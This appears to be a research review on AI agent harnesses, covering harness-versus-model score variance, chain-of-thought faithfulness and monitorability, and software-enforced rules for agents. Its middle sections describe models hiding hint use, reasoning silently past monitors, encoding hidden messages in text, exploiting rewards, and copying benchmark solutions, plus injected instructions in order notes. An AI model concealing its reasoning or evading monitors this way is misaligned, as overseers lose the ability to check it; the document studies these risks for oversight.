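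Here V is the value of a correct result, ΔP is the increase in the share of correct results, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, ΔF is the reduction in how often that happens, and ΔC is the added cost. The results are averages over several values of V. If accepting a wrong result costs $2, a plan is worth $1.97 per run and the verifier $1.53. If it costs $200, the plan is worth $35 and the verifier $97.

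The formula overstates the verifier's value because it gives full credit for correct results that the verifier withholds. This matters most when mistakes do little harm and correct results are valuable. The formula also leaves out the human work of writing plans and reviewing rejected results.

### Feedback and stored state

A comparison in *AgentOrch* comes closer than GVS5H to isolating the effect of outside feedback. Liu and colleagues had a model write a complete program for a business procedure, then ran the program and showed the model the tool calls, results and errors. The model then rewrote the program. Accuracy rose for all eight models tested, by an average of 6.18 points. It rose by 6.13 points on inputs not used for feedback, so the models were not merely fixing the cases they had seen. The study did not measure rewriting without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having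 another attempt.

By contrast, agents that checked and repaired their own work in Zhang and colleagues' study did no better than the basic agent. The tasks and models differ, so comparing the two results does not directly show how much real test results add to a model's own judgement. The results do suggest that a repair loop in a harness is not useful merely because it uses more computation.

The table shows which comparison comes closest to isolating each possible cause.

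| Possible cause | Closest comparison | What makes the result uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Lwin and Kumar: fixed program or model as controller | The model-directed version used more tokens |
| More computation | Yang and Shi: the same team with and without a token limit | The team's manager lacked the tool definitions |
| More information | Zhang and colleagues: real plans or shuffled words | The plans may have revealed the customer's wishes |
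| Outside feedback | Liu and colleagues: programs before and after the model saw them run | The model also had another attempt |
| Stored state | None of these studies | |

Tran and Kiela give both systems the same thinking limit. This narrows the difference in computation but does not remove it, because the systems can use different amounts below the limit. Gao and colleagues change computation, test results, stored state and control together. Their large gains are useful to a buyer but hard to attribute to any one of these changes.

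Stored state is the least tested of the five causes. The execution lineage experiments gave one side both the stored artifacts and a correct map of their dependencies, so the two sides also had different information. In the tests of recursive language models, keeping the prompt in a file helped most when the prompt was too long for the model to read at once. When the input does fit, the value of keeping notes between calls is still unclear. Running GVS5H with the same number of calls and the same test-runner, but deleting the notes and plan after every round, could test this directly.

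## Does the surrounding software still matter as models get stronger?

The surrounding software, or harness, still matters for strong models, but the choice between good harnesses often affects cost more than success. On familiar software repair tasks, switching harnesses changes about as many results as rerunning the same one. The harness can matter more for weaker models, for newer kinds of tasks, and in particular pairings of model and harness.

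### The bitter lesson and the control loop

Arguments against elaborate harnesses often start from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton argues that researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. In chess, for example, deep search beat programs designed around human knowledge of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

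Applied to agents, the argument is that a hand-designed harness contains human knowledge that a better model will make unnecessary. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who says developers once built systems that called models such as GPT-4o many times to get reasoning behaviour, which reasoning models later produced without that software. Brown expects better models to replace much of today's scaffolding too. Boris Cherny of Anthropic describes Claude Code as "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". Latent.Space also notes that people who make this argument tend to sell models, and that their opponents tend to sell harnesses.

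Sutton's argument applies to some harnesses more than others. A fixed pipeline that copies how its author fixes bugs contains the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns about. A recursive language model, which chooses how to divide the work and can use more computation on it, is closer to a general method.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that when the task is long and the models are about equally capable, the harness often determines more of an agent's performance than the model does. They treat an agent as a control system in which the model receives only what the harness puts in its context, including any report that an action failed. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still depends on the harness to detect and recover from them. They add that as Anthropic's models improved,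 the company redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing those parts.

This argument explains why an agent needs some harness, but it does not show that an elaborate harness beats a simple one, because an ordinary agent loop already returns results and error messages to the model.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but that a task longer than the context window will always need some harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why models may not easily learn to do without a harness. A model that can perform each step may still be unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. For example, it might judge single partial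 solutions well but be unable to carry out a whole backtracking search internally. A larger model or a longer chain of thought might overcome this.

### Dividing up the variation in scores

To measure how much the harness matters, researchers can run every model in every harness several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model m in harness h on run r as

yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

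μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is how far the model's own average is from μ, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction γₘₕ is the part of the pair's average that those three terms don't account for, and εₘₕᵣ is the difference between one run's score and the pair's average. Squaring each term except μ and averaging over all the runs gives four variances that add up to the total variance.

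Suppose two models each run twice in two harnesses, with these scores:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 42, 46 | 58, 62 | 52 |
| Stronger model | 66, 70 | 66, 70 | 68 |
| Average | 56 | 64 | 60 |

The models' averages are 8 points above and below 60, so the model contributes 8² = 64 to the variance. The harnesses' averages are 4 points above and below 60, which adds 4² = 16. If the two effects simply added, the weaker model would score 60 − 8 − 4 = 48 in harness X, but it averages 44. Every model-harness pair differs by 4 points from the score predicted this way, so the interaction adds another 16. Each run is 2 points from its pair's average, which adds 4. The total variance is 100, so the model accounts for 64% of it, the harness for 16%, the interaction for 16% and reruns for 4%.

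These shares depend heavily on which models are tested. If the stronger model is replaced by one that averages 46 in harness X and 62 in harness Y, with the same variation between runs, the harness's share rises to 93% and the model's falls to about 1%. The harnesses are unchanged, and switching from X to Y still raises the weaker model's score by 16 points. The harness's share will therefore tend to be larger, and the model's smaller, in a study of similar models than in one that mixes strong and weak models.

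Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the choice of harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%.

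Harnesses often differed in whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the two kinds of task where the researchers measured this, answer rates differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

### 38% or 14% of the variation

Public leaderboards contain many more runs, but teams choose which models and harnesses to submit. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified with a statistical model that estimates each agent's ability, adjusted for task difficulty. The language model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the harness for 38%, and the particular combination of the two for 9%. That 9% includes both the interaction between model and harness and differences between runs.

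The 38% is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. If a model and a harness each appear only once, in the same run, the data can't show which one caused a good score. The split between them then depends mostly on the statistical model's assumptions.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model used at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. In this group, the model accounted for 81%, the harness for 14% and their pairing for 5%. With only ten models and ten harnesses, the harness's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, so this result doesn't rule out the original 38%.

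Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, provides better evidence because more of its models have run in several harnesses. Across 143 runs, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, the harness for 8% (plausible range 4% to 14%), and their particular pairing for 4%. Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the analysis. When the model and harness had both appeared in other runs, the predictions were off by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 when using only the average of the model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, knowing the harness did not improve predictions for new pairs.

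A harness can suit one model much better than another, which an average can hide. EPAM's coding agent solved 53% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's best result among the overlapping runs. With GPT-4o it solved only 26%, although GPT-4o solved 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Bulut warns that these effects may not be causal, because teams choose models and harnesses together.

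### A different harness compared with a rerun

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) separated harness effects from ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a command line. They also repeated runs without changing anything.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun switched 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. No harness was best for every model. On most of the remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

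A comparison based on one run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some larger differences were probably real, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

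Cost varied more. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was under 10%. The simplest harness wasn't always the cheapest to run. Mini-SWE-agent's standing instructions are much shorter than Claude Code's, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in Mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

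These results don't prove that the harnesses are equally good. With only 45 tasks, a comparison of two runs would detect a real difference of 13 points about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, it could easily miss a difference of less than 5 points.

### Six leading models and one change of harness

The best-known evidence that harnesses matter comes from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point range across all six models.

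The six models were all near the top of the leaderboard, so their scores were bound to be close. The comparison also covers only two harnesses for one model, and the figures come from Morph, a vendor.

The benchmark also had faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. It also found that one frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and that the model solved only 237 of those when it couldn't access the solutions. A harness with web access can therefore raise a score by letting the model look up the answer. Nobody has shown that this explains the gain for Claude Opus 4.5, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the tasks, which leaves almost no room for a better harness to raise the score.

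Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, comparing three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or checks and did not shorten the history. The improved one added retries and shortened the history, and the full one added checks and could return to earlier states. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
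|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In these averages, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. As in the second version of the numerical example, the harness's share is large because the researchers chose models with similar scores and harnesses that differed a lot. Still, the full harness helped all three models, by 8.5 to 13 points. The models' ranking also changed between harnesses, but most of the gaps between them were 3 points or less. By comparison, Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs on the whole benchmark varied by up to 6 points.

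### Do stronger models gain less?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard results for the same models in different harnesses. OpenHands, a more complex harness than mini-SWE-agent, outscored it by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The lead of SWE-agent, another harness, over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points to 4.1. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaps depend on the same mini-SWE-agent score of 52.8%. Bulut excluded what appears to be that run because its task-by-task results contradicted the reported score.

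The trend also depends on how one measures a gain. A third harness, listed as "Tools", beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. As a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent had failed, however, these gains were nearly equal, at 22% and 21%. The gain for OpenHands still fell by this measure, from 29% to 16%. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found a similar problem with small local models, where the choice of measure could reverse the apparent trend.

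Hu and colleagues ran 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. Among DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode helped the weakest a little, some intermediate ones more, and the strongest almost not at all (34.3% in OpenCode, 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent). This may be because weak models can't use a complex harness such as OpenCode well and strong models don't need one.

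Stronger models gained more from the surrounding software on less familiar tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the latest models consistently did better on it in OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 with Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have been specially trained on repair tasks, which would make them less dependent on a harness for those tasks. They ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gains may differ in normal use.

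Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found no such benefit on machine learning tasks. They gave agents up to 24 hours to build a system that makes predictions from data. They compared four elaborate harnesses, some with search programs or teams of agents, to one long session of a simple coding agent under the same time limit. With every frontier model tested, the single session did at least as well. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness had a higher average, though the difference was uncertain.

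These two studies' results may be compatible, because the studies define a simple harness differently. Brilliantov and colleagues built their simple agent on OpenCode, which Hu and colleagues used as their complex harness. Good tools for files and code may help a strong model, while further layers of search or coordination add little. In the machine learning study, the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code, instead of asking it to write a complete script in one reply.

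### Why the results conflict

How much the harness matters depends on what a study compares. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports a larger effect from changing the harness than from changing the model. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports the reverse. The table lists both results alongside the two comparisons by Zhang and colleagues.

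| | Difference between models | Difference between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 4.9 points, six leading models | 9.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses |
| Zhang and colleagues' own test | 2.5–5.0 points, three similar models | 8.5–13.0 points, minimal to full |
| *DeltaScience* | 5.1–6.0 points, HY4 against two others | 11.0 points, HY4 in two harnesses |
| *InfoOrgBench* | 27.2 points, nine models | 1.3 points, averaged over models |

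*DeltaScience* compared HY4 with other models, including HY4's own Flash version. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of models, testing eight, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, in two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 29.8 points between harnesses, while the top thirty entries spanned only 8.8 points. Selection can widen this contrast, because the first figure is the largest difference found for any model and the second comes from entries selected for their high scores.

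Score differences that appear to come from the harness can also come from a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

### Whole products and the call for disclosure

Most of these studies compare whole products that differ in their prompts, tools, limits and handling of long histories. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model work with files and mostly let it choose the next step, so their similar scores are little evidence of whether external state or explicit control is useful. The machine learning study is more informative because its simple agent chose its own search strategy but kept its code and earlier attempts on disk. The result is therefore evidence against having a program direct the search, but not against storing work outside the model.

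The studies also measure success rates, which can hide differences that matter to someone responsible for an agent. Two runs can have almost the same pass rate but succeed on different tasks, as the 13% of changed outcomes shows. Two harnesses could also score equally well even if only one makes it impossible to open a pull request before the tests pass.

Zhang and colleagues want every published agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the harness, the software around the model. The card would list the tools, step limits, context handling, retry rules, final checks, agent permissions, logs and the points at which a person must approve an action. To compare models, they recommend using one disclosed harness throughout or testing at least two models in at least two harnesses. The first option gives a clear ranking, but only for that harness. Liu and Han would add a rerun to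 every comparison.

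## Does a stored record show how the model reasoned?

A stored record can show what an agent did and, if the harness saves enough, the input to each model call. It can't establish why the model produced an output, because the computation behind that output happens inside the call. The model's written reasoning is useful evidence about this computation, but models often leave out things that influenced their answers.

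### Three questions about one recommendation

Suppose the telehealth agent recommends delaying the expansion, and the health system's board asks how the agent reached that recommendation. The board may want to know which steps ran and what each one returned, or what information the recommendation step had, such as the latest cost figures. Or it may want to know why the model chose a delay when the same figures could have supported a smaller expansion.

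| | What happened | What information the step had | Why the model produced its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace** | Yes, for every logged call and tool use | Yes, if it includes the exact prompt | No |
| **Artifact with its lineage** | Which step made it | The declared inputs, which may not be everything | No |
| **Chain of thought** | Only the model's own account | Only what the model mentions | Some evidence, but no proof |

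A trace needs to include the exact prompt because the harness may have shortened the history just before the call. Part of that prompt may still be unreadable, like the encrypted item in Codex's compacted history.

An artifact's lineage lists the earlier artifacts that a step received. This shows that the cost figures were available, but not that they affected the result. Rosen and Rosen also distinguish preserved lineage from a rationale that someone reconstructs later. If the board asks the agent a week later why it recommended a delay, the model will read the memo in a new call and write a plausible reason. That reason may have played no part in the original recommendation.

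Chain of thought is the only one of these records that appears to explain the choice. Researchers call it faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer. Monitorability is a broader idea. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought that leaves out an influence on the answer can still help with monitoring, for example by revealing that a coding agent plans to skip the tests.

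### Testing written reasoning with a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers A. They then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a note that an expert favours C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, so they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The score is the share of changed answers for which it does:

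faithfulness = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They added suggested answers from a supposed expert, or arranged the example questions so that the correct answers followed a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answers and did not mention the cues.

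The models in that study were not trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models that had this training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a longer chain isn't necessarily a fuller account. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, and the models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

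Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion, but 35.5% of those that relied on consistency with an earlier answer.

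These percentages depend on the grader. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests the models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a harness that saves only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

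The test may also make written reasoning look less informative than it is on difficult work. A model can copy an expert's suggestion without working anything out, so it need not mention it. Emmons and colleagues found that when a hint requires computation to use, models have to write that computation in the chain of thought. Dhoot replicated this on eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. This gives readers some protection, but only on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing.

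### Harder problems without visible reasoning

That protection weakened considerably in late 2026. AISI tested how hard a math problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

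*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the model can solve half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the analysis had to add imaginary longer tasks and assume the model would fail them all. If the model must succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the limit drops below two minutes.

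The same analysis also tested adding text that contains no information about the problem. Putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 77% to about 89%. The numbers probably help because the model can do useful computation while it processes them. A person who read the full prompt and answer would find no sign of that computation.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes better unwritten reasoning to base models that predict text more accurately and to some changes in architecture, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found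 that early reinforcement learning could make reasoning more informative, though this depended heavily on the training data.

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' control over their reasoning text as surprisingly low. By December, AISI's tests had found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told.

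Written reasoning still helps monitors catch misbehaviour. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, monitors caught GPT-5 doing forbidden side tasks over 50 percentage points more often when they could read its reasoning. The benefit was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* also finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

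### When the next step can read only the artifact

External structure allows some conclusions that don't depend on the model's account of itself. Suppose the harness runs the recommendation step in a fresh context, without tools, and gives it only the criteria and the claim matrix. Anything in the source documents that affected the recommendation must then have passed through those two artifacts. If X is the source documents, M the artifacts and Y the recommendation, then

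P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M)

Once the artifacts are fixed, the documents therefore have no further effect on the recommendation, whether or not the model's written reasoning is faithful.

Suppose one of the documents is a letter from a telehealth software vendor. If the agent keeps everything in one transcript, the letter is still in the prompt when the model writes its recommendation, and a reviewer can't tell from the log whether it influenced the result. If the recommendation step receives only the artifacts, the reviewer can search the claim matrix for claims that came from the letter. If there are none, the letter can't have supplied a claim directly to the recommendation.

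MAKER's calls and the sub-calls of a recursive language model already work this way. Saving files alone is not enough. A coding agent that writes its plan to disk usually keeps its transcript too, so its next action may depend on something missing from the plan.

The guarantee fails if the step has another source of information, such as a search tool or a memory of earlier sessions. It also covers only the source documents, so the model may still use knowledge of telehealth from its training that does not appear in the artifacts.

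Isolation also limits how far unwritten reasoning can extend. A conclusion the model reached silently while making the claim matrix is lost after that call unless something in the matrix conveys it or the model works it out again in a later call. GPT-6 Astra may do the equivalent of 40 minutes of a student's work without writing anything down, but a project that takes days still needs text or files to connect its steps.

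### What remains hidden

The artifacts show what passed from one call to the next, but the reasoning inside each call is still hidden. The system in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) makes this boundary easy to see. To analyse a problem such as a logistics plan, a model lists the important variables and scores how strongly each one affects every other, from 0 to 3, with a plus or minus sign. An ordinary program then adds up each variable's effects on the others and, separately, their effects on it, and labels the variable "critical" if both totals are above average.

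A reader can therefore add up the scores to check, for example, why the program classified fuel prices as critical, but the matrix doesn't show why the model gave one of those effects a 3 instead of a 1. Pehlke and Jansen state that they don't aim to make the model's internal computation transparent. Visible steps also need not match expert judgement. Over 100 runs, the system's variables matched those in a human study of the same logistics case 55.5% of the time on average.

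Even if the system stored a reason beside each score, the reason might not show how the model chose that score. In another part of the system, a model assigns payoffs to the possible outcomes of a game and writes a short rationale with the numbers. The rationale may describe what determined the payoffs, or the model may have written it to fit numbers it would have chosen anyway. Storing the rationale in a labelled field makes it easier to find but doesn't make it more likely to be faithful.

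Text can also carry more than its apparent meaning. The telehealth letter might add no claim to the matrix but still lead the model to write "costs will probably fall" instead of "costs may fall". In the recommendation step, the model would read the stronger wording and might give it more weight. The equation above would still hold, because the letter's influence passed through the artifact, but a reviewer looking for the letter's claims would miss that influence.

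A model could also hide information deliberately. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. This work doesn't show that agents commonly do so.

A strict format reduces the room for hidden messages but doesn't remove it. In Pehlke and Jansen's matrix, each entry has four possible strengths and two possible signs, so it can hold at most three bits. With 20 variables there are 380 entries, which can hold up to 1,140 bits, or about 140 characters of text. A model that used the scores this way would usually have to make some of them wrong, which gives a reviewer a chance to notice. Free prose has far more room for hidden messages, and a reviewer would find it harder to say what the correct wording should have been.

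### Changing an artifact to see what follows

Researchers can test whether a record affects later work by changing the record. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot between tasks. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a version for agents that replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, reruns everything after it and compares the final answers.

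In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to structured records. In one of their tasks, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then gives a score. They changed some of the marks, returned the edited rubric to the model with the student's answer, and asked for the score again. The correct score is the sum of the points from the edited rubric, so each edit has exactly one correct result.

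Similar tests covered fact-checking, statements about tables, and predicting what a short program returns. For the two largest of the 12 models, the table shows how often the final answer agreed with the record.

| Record that the researchers edited | Llama-3.1-70B, before edit | After edit | Qwen3-235B, before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rubric | 70% | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| Answers to questions about a claim | 81% | 74% | 45% | 12% |
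| Query about a table | 47% | 64% | 66% | 77% |
| Step-by-step values of a program's variables | 60% | 47% | 74% | 17% |

Both models used the edited rubric about as reliably as their own. Qwen3-235B mostly ignored the edited program values, probably because it could work out the result from the program. The pattern was similar among Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' answers agreed more often with the values they had written, but this gain mostly disappeared when the values were edited. Agreement between a record and an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the record, since the model may have produced both from the same input.

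Ignoring a false value in the record can help a model answer correctly, but ignoring the record is a problem when a person has edited it to correct the model. Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that fixed one. A doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist might therefore find that the diagnosis doesn't change. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers could test corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

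The models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Newer models may follow edits better. In the study, stronger instructions helped only a little, but training the models to follow edited records helped substantially.

The problem also largely disappeared when an outside program worked out the final answer from the record. For the rubric, the model passed its true-or-false marks to a tool, which added up the points. Young describes an earlier system, Faithful CoT, that goes further. Its model translates a question into code, and a program runs the code to get the answer. In these designs the answer has to follow from the record, but someone must be able to write the rule that connects them, which is easy for a chemistry score and much harder for a telehealth recommendation.

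For the telehealth memo, a tester could remove the budget-neutrality requirement from the criteria and rerun the later steps several times. Because a model's output varies, the tester would also need several reruns with the original criteria. If the recommendation to delay disappears only when the requirement is removed, the requirement probably contributed to it. If the recommendation remains, the model may have ignored the criteria, or the other evidence may have been enough to justify waiting. The harness could narrow this down by changing one claim at a time, though each test would show only what affects the recommendation, not how the model weighs it.

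## Which rules can software enforce that a prompt can only request?

Software can enforce a rule if it can check whether the rule's conditions hold and block the action when they don't. For example, it can enforce "No refund without identity verification" but not "Refund customers who have a reasonable complaint", because someone has to judge what is reasonable.

### One refund rule in three places

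Suppose a shop's customer service agent can look up orders, verify a customer's identity and issue refunds, and the shop requires it to verify identity before issuing a refund. The shop can put this rule in the prompt, in a state machine that controls the conversation, or in the refund tool itself.

A prompt might state the rule as "Never issue a refund before verifying the customer's identity." The refund tool works whether or not the model follows this instruction, so the model can break the rule simply by calling the tool too early. It might overlook the instruction in a long prompt, accept a customer's claim to have already passed the check, or follow instructions that an attacker has put in an order note.

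With a state machine, the harness can withhold the refund tool until the identity service reports a match and the conversation moves to a "verified" state. Salesforce's script withholds bank transfers in a similar way. The model can't trigger this change by writing that the customer is verified. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls, which rely on real tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. The rule can now fail only if the software has a fault or a gap. For example, the harness might stay in the verified state when the conversation turns to another customer's order, or it might leave a second tool that issues store credit available in every state.

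With a permission check, the service that pays refunds checks that the customer who owns the order has a verification record, and refuses the refund if not. It does this for every request, including those from other agents and employees' programs, so a fault in the state machine can't release the money. The rule fails only if the check or the record is wrong, or if someone has credentials that bypass the service.

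In all three versions, a thief who knows the customer's personal details can still pass the identity check. The software can ensure that the check took place and succeeded, but not that the person is the customer.

### Types, approvals and sandboxes

Developers can also enforce rules through the types of a tool's inputs. A simple type might require a refund amount to be positive. With a stricter type, the refund function might accept only a `VerifiedCustomer`, which only the identity service can create. If the agent's code passes an ordinary name instead, the code won't compile.

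*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to secret documents. The agent writes code in the programming language Scala, and each document arrives inside a `Classified` container. The code can transform the contents, for example by having an isolated model summarise them, but only with functions that can't write files or use the network. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule before it runs. This protection covers every input, not just tested ones, but it depends on the compiler and the library of trusted functions being correct.

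The harness can pause and ask a person before taking an action that is hard to undo. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the user has to confirm the transfer first. This catches a transfer to the wrong Bob if the user reads the request.

In OpenShell, a sandbox that Red Hat includes in its AI software, the Linux kernel limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach, so the limits don't depend on the agent's own code. But a sandbox doesn't check what a request means. If the agent is allowed to contact the refund service, the sandbox won't block a refund to an unverified customer.

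### Checking each action before it runs

AgentSpec lets developers write rules that the harness checks during a run. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the condition to check and the response. The refund rule could look like this:

```
rule @refund_needs_identity
trigger Refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions. They wrote rules from descriptions of 25 kinds of risk, then gave a coding agent instructions involving those same risks. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. In two of the 25 categories, the programs did not contain the intended flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%.

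However, the rules only stopped these programs for review, and Wang and colleagues then let 58 of them, about one in six, run as harmless. The 91% therefore measures how often the rules stopped a program for human review.

They also tested a household robot agent on hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules, the agent carried out none of them, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, now an old model, were weaker, catching about 71% of the robot hazards and 87% of the risky code.

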